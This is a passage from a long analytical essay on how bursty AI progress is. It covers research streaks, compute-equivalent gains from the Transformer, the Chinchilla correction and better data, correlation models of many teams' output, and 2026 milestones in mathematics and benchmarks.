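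The rule is less decisive when the failure rates are close. An easy task that takes half an hour and works 90 percent of the time has a failure rate of 0.21 per hour, and a hard one that takes four hours and works 40 percent of the time has a rate of 0.23, so the hard task should come first by a small margin. But if failures appear only at the end of a task, starting with the easy one saves 24 minutes on average and starting with the hard one saves 18. Steinhardt admits that the probabilities are guesses in practice and recommends finding quick tests for every risky part before completing any of those parts. For instance, a few thousand examples may show whether a dataset is suitable before anyone spends weeks preparing all of it.

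Some dry spells last because many attempts fail for the same reason. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they all had the same flaw, and says the evidence had been there after a couple of weeks. Dry spells may also last because several parts of an experiment have to be right before it shows any sign of working. If each of three parts has ten options and only one combination works, a researcher trying combinations at random without repeats will need about 500 attempts on average. Testing each part separately would take about 17. Finding a shared flaw, or a way to test the parts separately, could end a long dry spell and make several successes possible soon afterwards.

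This account is one person's retrospective. If successes arrived at a constant average rate of one every four months, a given year would have a 5 percent chance of having none. The change in Steinhardt's output was probably more than luck, but people tend to change their methods after an unusually bad period, when their results would often have improved anyway. Steinhardt also says other changes contributed. The arithmetic for ordering tasks is sound, but nothing comparable supports the prediction that readers will at least double their productivity.

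### From individual careers to laboratories

Many of the streaks credited to individual scientists are streaks of teams. Of the streaks that Higashide and colleagues found, 65 percent included a co-author who appeared on at least three of the streak's five papers, and about 40 percent included a paper with ten or more authors. Streaks were about ten times as likely as other periods to include a paper with more than 100 authors. One successful project of that size could give dozens of people a streak at once, so the number of individual streaks is a poor guide to the number of successful teams.

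The 2021 follow-up found that scientists tended to work in smaller teams before a streak and larger ones during it. A laboratory might do the same by letting a few people try many directions, then moving more staff to the best one. But a large laboratory can also have one group explore while another develops an earlier discovery, so its total output might never show the sequence seen in a single career.

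*Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific laboratories allocate their resources, provides some evidence that exploration helps at this level. In its simulations, the number of papers and citations would have fallen substantially if the laboratories had not explored. This result concerns their total output and doesn't show whether their successes came in streaks.

A laboratory's burstiness depends on how closely its members' work is connected. Suppose five researchers each spend a fifth of their careers in a streak. If their streaks are independent, at any given time there is a 33 percent chance that none of them is in a streak and a 6 percent chance that at least three are. If all five work on the same idea, their streaks may coincide, and the laboratory would then have good and bad years much like a single researcher's.

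The career studies are least useful for short-term forecasts. A scientist's streak typically lasts several years, so a three-month forecast will usually fall entirely inside or outside one. Forecasters cannot tell which from ten-year citation counts, because the streak is normally over by the time the counts are available. An AI laboratory can see within days whether a new method lowers the validation loss, and its recent results are a better guide to its next few months than its members' publication histories.

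## How much progress comes from a few large ideas

Forecasts depend on the size of advances as well as their timing. If most progress comes from a few large ideas, a forecaster may see years of modest gains and then one advance that adds more than all of them combined.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare different kinds of advances by how much computation each one saves, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose training a model to a certain validation loss takes 10²¹ FLOP with the old method and 2.5 × 10²⁰ with a new one. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because it needs a quarter of the computation.

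*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes gains of about 2 times, and once in a while gains of about 10 times. Independent gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a tenfold gain is half of a hundredfold gain and equals about 13 gains of 1.2 times. How much the large gains contribute therefore depends on how often they occur.

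### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how much such gains add up to. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard formula for the loss L of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues then let the contribution of each weight and token grow at a constant annual rate. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that compounds to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000, though later papers usually quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.

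Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also assumed a smooth trend by building a constant rate into the formula. When they allowed the rate to change once, progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017, but with other cut-off years the rates before and after differed little. The data were too sparse to rule out smaller changes, so they can't show whether progress came in bursts.

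The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that laboratories choose how much data and computation to use partly based on how good their methods are, which can distort the estimate. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The formula divides by β to estimate the rate of progress, so using the experimental value as a first correction makes that rate about nine times slower. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would reduce 22,000 to about 3.

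Whitfill doesn't treat this as a firm result, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent if laboratories with better methods tended to use more data, and at 93 percent if they tended to use less.

Newer estimates are higher but no more certain. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Ho guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes gains from better data and post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far, and estimates a 60-fold fall per year.

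### Small changes that overlap

None of these estimates identifies the ideas responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000 figure from individual changes. They have revised many of the numbers since publishing the first version in November 2025.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern model with an alternative, usually an older one, and measure how much more computation it then needs. Their model was a Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with 3.6 million weights. The gains were modest:

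| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimizer (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output | 1.17 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | below 1.05 |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of model, gives a total of 21.7 times, but the actual difference between the LSTM and the modern Transformer was 7.9 times. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the newer changes at once, the Transformer needed 1.33 times as much computation, compared with the 3.55 times implied by the separate results. On a logarithmic scale, the four changes together produced less than a quarter of the predicted gain.

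The likely reason is that the parts of a modern model work best with each other. An old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original one, so swapping in old parts one at a time exaggerates what each modern part contributed. The measurements are also somewhat unstable. The two combined gains would be 5.9 and 2.7, instead of 7.9 and 1.33, if they were calculated from individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Either way, a forecaster who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers will probably overestimate their combined effect.

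Published estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76 times, but 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

### Two changes that grow with scale

The ablations all used a very small model, and some ideas save more when models are larger. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights and the largest Transformer 29 million. With C for the training computation in FLOP, and 1.9 as the unavoidable loss, the results fitted two power laws:

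- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At the scale of models in 2017, the curves imply 77 times as much. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its compute-equivalent gain by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, whereas a scale-independent one gives the same gain for small and large models.

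The other large change concerned how to divide computation between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that someone with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the researchers behind a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for what the correction saves, which gives these values:

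| Training computation (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the error cost nothing. At 10²³, it wasted more than four fifths of the computation.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the computation of a typical notable model in 2023:

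| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the total. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts models, which have a published factor of 2. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data and smaller innovations might explain the difference.

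### Discovery and payoff years apart

A scale-dependent idea can keep producing gains long after people stop improving it. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in training computation for notable models at 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a Transformer's measured gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, or almost 19-fold in six years, without any new ideas. Against an ordinary Transformer, the same series of mixture-of-experts models has a constant twofold gain. Efficiency can therefore improve smoothly even with very few discoveries.

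This may explain why Ho and colleagues found a gain of only 7.2 times for the Transformer, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They estimated this by adding a term to their main formula that lowers every Transformer's loss by the same proportion, whatever its size. Much of the later growth in the Transformer's advantage could therefore appear as general progress. They also tried versions of the formula in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted almost as well. The two explanations are hard to separate because computation and time rose together in their data.

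A scale-dependent idea can also look useless when researchers first test it. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its relative efficiency grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in computation. In a test at 10¹⁶ FLOP, it would need almost six times as much computation as the old method, and an agent like autoresearch would discard it. At 10²² FLOP, the old method would need 33 times as much computation as the new one. Researchers can't tell from the hit rate in small experiments how many of the discarded ideas are like this.

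Josephson describes a real case, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint. It became important only once models were much larger. Training models to reason may be similar, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, and a model that almost never succeeds produces few of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence.

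It is less clear whether finding such ideas takes a lot of computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the computation used for the original papers' experiments on 36 innovations found in two leading open models. The experiments in the Transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. But Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failures and most of the later work that showed an idea still helped in large models. Josephson stresses this later work, arguing that researchers needed large experiments to show the value of the best ideas.

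Progress looks more sudden when researchers are late to find an idea whose advantage grows with scale. They found the Transformer early, so its advantage could grow gradually. If they had found it only in 2023, most of the gain would have arrived at once. Forethought adds that very late discoveries should be uncommon, because such ideas become easier to notice as computation grows and even a poor version beats the old method by a wide margin. The Chinchilla correction fits this account, since it appeared two years after the original error, when it offered perhaps a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models.

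The same reasoning implies that measured progress would slow if computation stopped growing. Using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with a 155-fold gain if computation had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the smaller gain would still come from the Transformer.

### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

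The main weakness of the 3,360 estimate is that it extrapolates from LSTM runs that stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute. In the post for Epoch AI, Ho finds the argument for scale-dependence convincing overall but calls the extrapolation heroic.

A small error in the exponents makes a large difference over that range. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the fitted coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though the fitted curves then no longer match the losses they measured. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The ranking of the changes is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of the total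 gain, and the 6.5-fold shortfall could easily be an extrapolation error.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of baseline. The LSTM had a single layer, and a two-layer version did worse at every size tested. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. All the models were trained on passages of 128 tokens, and the gap may be wider on longer ones.

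The estimate for "everything else" is probably too low. Forethought cites two later studies that found much larger gains from mixture-of-experts models, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with scale. If the 7-times figure is right, the total gain rises to nearly 12,000 times, and the share from the Transformer and Chinchilla changes falls from 88 to 77 percent. Counting mixture-of-experts as a third scale-dependent change would bring the combined share to about 97 percent, so progress would still come from very few ideas.

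The NanoGPT speedrun doesn't necessarily contradict these results, even though METR classified the changes behind 89 percent of its speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale, as shallow or moderate. The contest began with a Transformer, and its models stayed small. Small changes can easily account for most of the speedup when the largest idea is already in the starting code and nobody may use more computation.

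### Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so their experiments can't measure gains from better data. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates five kinds of progress:

- changes to the learning algorithm itself
- methods for handling longer texts
- more efficient use of particular hardware
- better data
- new abilities that are hard to express as savings, such as using tools

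Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Karpathy's nanochat, which reaches a similar benchmark score for $73. The 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from better use of the hardware. These factors are guesses chosen to be plausible, so they show only that Byrnes's account is consistent with the total.

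Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of their team replied that the paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by taking a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and training models on different combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

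Here, too, the gains overlapped. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times would have given 44.

The comparison starts in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, so it can't show that data mattered more than the Transformer. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text because they can't absorb as much. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but stopped helping when enough computation was used. Patel and Han add that many changes to models matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

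If most of the gains since 2019 came from data, many of them probably came in small steps, since much of the work on data consists of trying different filters and mixtures of text. Progress might then be steadier than the history of the Transformer suggests. But *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), which made the case for data a year earlier, also described signs that new algorithms, including Muon and reinforcement learning, were starting to contribute more.

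### A tenfold gain from reasoning models

The largest recent candidate for a single big idea is the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's benchmark scores. They based the estimate on a curve relating the training computation of earlier GPT models to their scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they estimated a gain of about nine times.

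On other benchmarks and models, the estimated gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. The comparison for Anthropic's models suggests that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, or about 3.2 times each for a tenfold gain. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues use, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth in training computation. A forecaster who extrapolated earlier models' scores on these benchmarks would not have predicted any of this gain.

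But the gain was very uneven. About 10 percent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photo was taken. Mathematics scores improved a lot, probably because answers in mathematics are easy to check, which makes it easier to train on them. An average over many benchmarks would have shown a smaller jump than the mathematics scores alone.

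The estimate also leaves out the extra computation needed to run reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it used extended thinking, which offset some of the computation saved in training. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and they ignored other improvements made in the meantime. They suggest that reasoning may have been a larger advance than the Transformer on these benchmarks. That is plausible if the Transformer's gain was 7.2-fold, but not if it was 77-fold or 352-fold.

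Even this advance was less sudden inside OpenAI than it looked from outside. The company reportedly had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released o1. The size of the first gain does not show whether progress stayed faster afterwards.

### Many small steps or a few leaps

People disagreed about how lumpy AI progress is long before these measurements. The economist Robin Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation, in AI as elsewhere, comes from many small advances. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects rare breakthroughs to matter more. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used none of what people had learned about the game and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change our beliefs about the usual size of advances, just as one large earthquake hardly changes our estimate of how often large earthquakes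 happen. Two in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. In most fields, the distribution of citations among papers has nearly the same shape once we divide each paper's count by the field's average. If AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. But citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of its contribution, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy its progress was. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely.

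In one discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that about 10 percent of progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. He thought that people working on a problem usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. The other participant gave the example of sorting, where some algorithms are vastly faster than others on long lists, but eventually conceded that performance improves more smoothly than ideas arrive, because turning an idea into better performance takes money and work.

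The newer estimates make 10 percent look low for algorithms alone. Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 percent of the algorithmic gain to the Transformer. Even if we count only its 77-fold advantage at 2017 scale, the Transformer accounts for about half, on a log scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

But a forecaster of AI capabilities needs to count all progress, including progress from using more computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that training computation grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. With that growth included, the Transformer's initial jump was 8 percent of total progress using Ho and colleagues' figure of a 7.2-fold gain, and 20 percent using Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77-fold. Christiano's guess falls within that range, even though one idea may have been responsible for most of the algorithmic progress.

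## When the bursts of many teams average out and when they coincide

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun set 15 records in one quarter and none in another. Overall AI progress depends on many teams, and it is steadier when their good quarters fall at different times. If those quarters coincide, adding more teams does little to smooth progress.

### Averaging over 25 teams

Suppose N equal teams each average m successes a quarter, with a standard deviation of cm, where c is each team's relative variation. If the teams are independent, their variances add, so the total has a mean of Nm, a standard deviation of cm√N, and a relative variation of c/√N.

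If the outputs of any two teams have a correlation of ρ, each pair of teams adds 2ρc²m² to the variance. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the relative variation of the total becomes

c√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

More teams shrink the second term but not the first, so the variation never falls below c√ρ.

| Number of teams | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00c | 1.00c | 1.00c |
| 5 | 0.45c | 0.53c | 0.66c |
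| 25 | 0.20c | 0.37c | 0.57c |
| 100 | 0.10c | 0.33c | 0.55c |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32c | 0.55c |

With a correlation of 0.3, 25 teams are only about as steady as three independent ones, and another 75 teams make hardly any difference.

The speedrun's quarterly counts of 0, 15, 4, 3 and 15 have a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 6.3, so c is about 0.86. Twenty-five independent contests like it would average 185 records a quarter, with a standard deviation of 32. If the totals roughly follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of quarters would have under 100 records. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of contests, the standard deviation would be 91, and about one in six quarters would have under 100 records.

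Averaging also reduces variation less when some teams produce more successes than others. If one team produces half of all successes and 24 others share the rest equally, the variation is 0.51c even when all 25 are independent. The formula also counts every success separately, but when several teams find the same improvement in the same quarter, the field benefits only once. A shared burst may therefore contain less progress than the same number of different improvements would.

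### The steadying effect of computation

Progress comes from growth in training computation as well as from better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods bring a 2.8-fold gain a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training computation grows 4.1-fold a year. If both figures are right, computation accounts for 58 percent of the combined progress on a logarithmic scale.

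If computation grew at the same rate every quarter, a quarter without new methods would still bring 58 percent of the average progress. Relative to its average, total progress would vary 42 percent as much as progress from methods alone. For the 25 correlated contests, this relative variation would fall from 0.49 to 0.21. Growing computation can also keep increasing the benefit of an old idea, as it did with the Transformer.

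In practice, computation grows less regularly than this. A company that opens a large data centre can suddenly train a much bigger model, and a shortage of chips would slow many companies at once. If growth in computation slowed, the bursts in methods would become more visible.

### Shared causes and triggered successes

Bursts can coincide because something outside the teams affects them all, or because one team's success helps the others. Statisticians describe the first case with a Cox process, in which the success rate itself varies at random. Team i's rate at time t is

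λᵢ(t) = μᵢX(t),

where μᵢ is the team's long-run average and X(t) is a random factor with a mean of 1 that all teams share. X might rise when a faster chip becomes available and fall when most researchers are preparing for a conference. For any given path of X, the teams' successes are independent.

Fairly small swings in X can produce a correlation of 0.3 between two teams. If v is the variance of X from quarter to quarter and each team averages m successes a quarter, the correlation is mv/(1 + mv). For teams that average four successes a quarter, it reaches 0.3 when the standard deviation of X is 0.33.

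The second case is a Hawkes process, which seismologists use to model aftershocks. The field's success rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tⱼ)),

where the sum covers all earlier successes, at times tⱼ. The background rate μ stays constant. Each success directly triggers α others on average, after an average delay of 1/β. Those can trigger more, so one initial success leads to 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) successes in total, including itself. If α is 1 or more, the average number has no limit.

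If α = 0.5 and the average delay is two weeks, each success initially raises the rate by 0.25 successes per week. This increase falls to 0.09 after two weeks and to almost nothing after two months. The model can cover separate teams by giving each pair its own α, since a team that publishes its code probably helps others more than a secretive one does.

Counts alone are not enough to distinguish a Cox process from a Hawkes process. In the speedrun, the variance of the quarterly counts is 5.4 times their mean. A Cox process would produce this ratio if X had a standard deviation of 0.77. A Hawkes process would also produce it if each record triggered 0.57 others on average and the delays were short compared with a quarter. Five quarters are too few to estimate either number well, but both are plausible.

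More detailed data would help distinguish a shared cause from triggering. A shared cause should raise the success rates even of teams that can't see each other's work, and the burst may begin before anyone has succeeded. If one team's success triggers others, it should affect only teams that know about it, and their solutions should reuse part of it. The best test is to hide some successes at random, or delay announcing them, and see whether other teams slow down. Records came faster in the open phases of the MATLAB contests, which suggests triggering, though the visible scores may also have helped.

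Without such evidence, we may never be able to answer the question from the dates alone. If unobserved events each set off a random batch of successes, a Cox process can describe those successes exactly, even though they look like a series of triggers and aftershocks.

Reasoning models are an example of how hard it is to tell whether one team's progress triggered that of others. OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1 in September 2024. By the end of March 2025, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google had all released reasoning models that scored higher than the best non-reasoning model on an index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that faster progress roughly coincided with the rise of these models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning at leading companies. OpenAI's success may have triggered the others, but its earlier release doesn't establish this, because one company would have finished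 first even if all four had started independently after seeing the same published research.

### Crowding after breakthroughs

A breakthrough can also make later bursts coincide by drawing researchers to the same topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for this concentration in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient of keyword use for each year. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears equally often and close to 1 if a few keywords account for almost all uses.

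It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to over 55 percent. Of the moves researchers made between AI, systems and theory, 54 percent were into AI.

Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as a new idea in the first year that at least ten papers use it, if at least ten also use it the next year. It dies after three years in a row without meeting that standard.

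The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. The number of active nouns also grew after each breakthrough, levelled off, and dropped below the ceiling of a fitted S-shaped curve, modestly after AlexNet and more steeply after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, a way to image molecules, and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

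If crowding raises the correlation between teams, a field can become burstier as it grows. Going from 25 to 50 teams at a correlation of 0.3 lowers the relative variation only from 0.57c to 0.56c. If the correlation also rises to 0.4, the variation increases to 0.64c. However, Lu and colleagues did not measure this correlation, and teams that write about the same topic may succeed at different times.

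Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas. Counting them treats a new name for an old method as a new idea and misses new methods described in familiar words. Because the threshold stays at ten papers as the number of papers grows, obscure words also qualify more easily over time. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases and with other software for finding nouns, but those checks don't address these problems.

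The recent declines are the least certain part. A noun's status depends on the following year's papers, so the count for 2024 depends on papers from 2025. Some of those may be missing, because the data come from a copy of the database made in December 2025. The curves are also uncertain, because Lu and colleagues fitted six numbers to each period, and the period from AlexNet to the Transformer has only about six yearly values. They consider the years since 2022 too few for a firm conclusion.

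Even a real decline in new nouns wouldn't necessarily mean slower progress in capabilities. Researchers may be getting more out of the ideas they already have, and benchmark scores rose quickly during the years when the share of new nouns was falling. Annual counts also can't show whether successes cluster within weeks or months.

### 372 mathematical results in one day

Mathematics in 2026 is a much clearer example of a shared cause. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

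OpenAI published 372 mathematical results on a single day, 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given one model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Of the results, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases.

If each of the 4,000 problems had an independent 9.3 percent chance of success, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about 18, or 5 percent of the expected number. Luck on individual problems therefore averages out almost completely, but the model's ability does not, because it affects every problem at once. A slightly older model might have solved very few of them.

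There is little sign that one solution led to the next. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. Some solutions do share ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favorite trick, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two very different problems. The model probably learned the trick from the published papers, which would make the trick another shared cause.

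Success at a second company also suggests that stronger models were the common factor. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The 372 papers may still trigger further successes. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the papers could use them in many other ways. A burst can therefore begin like a Cox process and continue like a Hawkes process.

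Two features of the data make this burst look sharper than the underlying progress. The 372 results share a publication date, but the unreleased model may have produced them over days or weeks. Open problems are also pass-or-fail tests that everyone has failed so far. AI models could get much better at mathematics for years without solving any of them, then solve many within months. Release dates and thresholds shape the measured progress of AI models in the same way.

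### Model releases and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Suppose a company's research raises its best model's score by one point a month, but the company releases a model only every four months. Outsiders see no progress between releases and then a jump of four points. If four equally good companies do this and release in different months, the best public score rises by one point every month. If they all release in the same month, the score rises by four points every four months, although the research is just as steady.

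The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows this in practice. Epoch AI introduced it because leading models were reaching the maximum score on individual benchmarks, which made them hard to compare. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The 12 gaps between them have a mean of 52.9 days and a standard deviation of 25.2, which gives a burstiness parameter of −0.35, or −0.39 with Kim and Jo's correction. The parameter for the speedrun's first 40 gaps was 0.34. The reasoning-model records came more regularly than a Poisson process would usually produce, probably because several competing companies were releasing products on a fairly regular schedule.

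The gains were less regular in size. The full version of o1 added 6.0 points in December 2024, almost a quarter of the total gain over the period, while GPT-5 Pro added only 0.3. Some of the smallest gains may not be real, since a typical score is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that set these records, Google two and Anthropic one, so the index's steadiness can't come mainly from averaging over many companies. It probably comes more from growing computation, planned releases and the many benchmarks behind each score.

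The best score can also hide progress by other companies. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no later model has led for much more than three months. Other companies were catching up during GPT-4's lead. Google's PaLM 2 scored 115 in May 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, just above GPT-4. A forecaster who followed only the best score would have seen no progress during this time.

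### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

A single benchmark can move much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI agents learn to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard set-up, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

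Such a jump does not require a sudden change in ability. Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve, with

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)),

where p is the score and a is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the test. A score of 1 percent corresponds to a = −4.6, and 79 percent to a = 1.3. If a rose by the same amount every month for eight months, the score would be 4 percent after two months, 16 percent after four, 46 percent after six and 79 percent after eight. The first four months would add 15 percentage points and the last four 63.

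This is an illustration, since nobody can read a model's ability directly from its ARC-AGI-3 score, but it shows why a benchmark gives poor early warning when scores are near its floor. A benchmark also can't register further progress once a model reaches its ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, so no later model can score higher on that set-up. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, a difference of about 30 points due to testing conditions alone.

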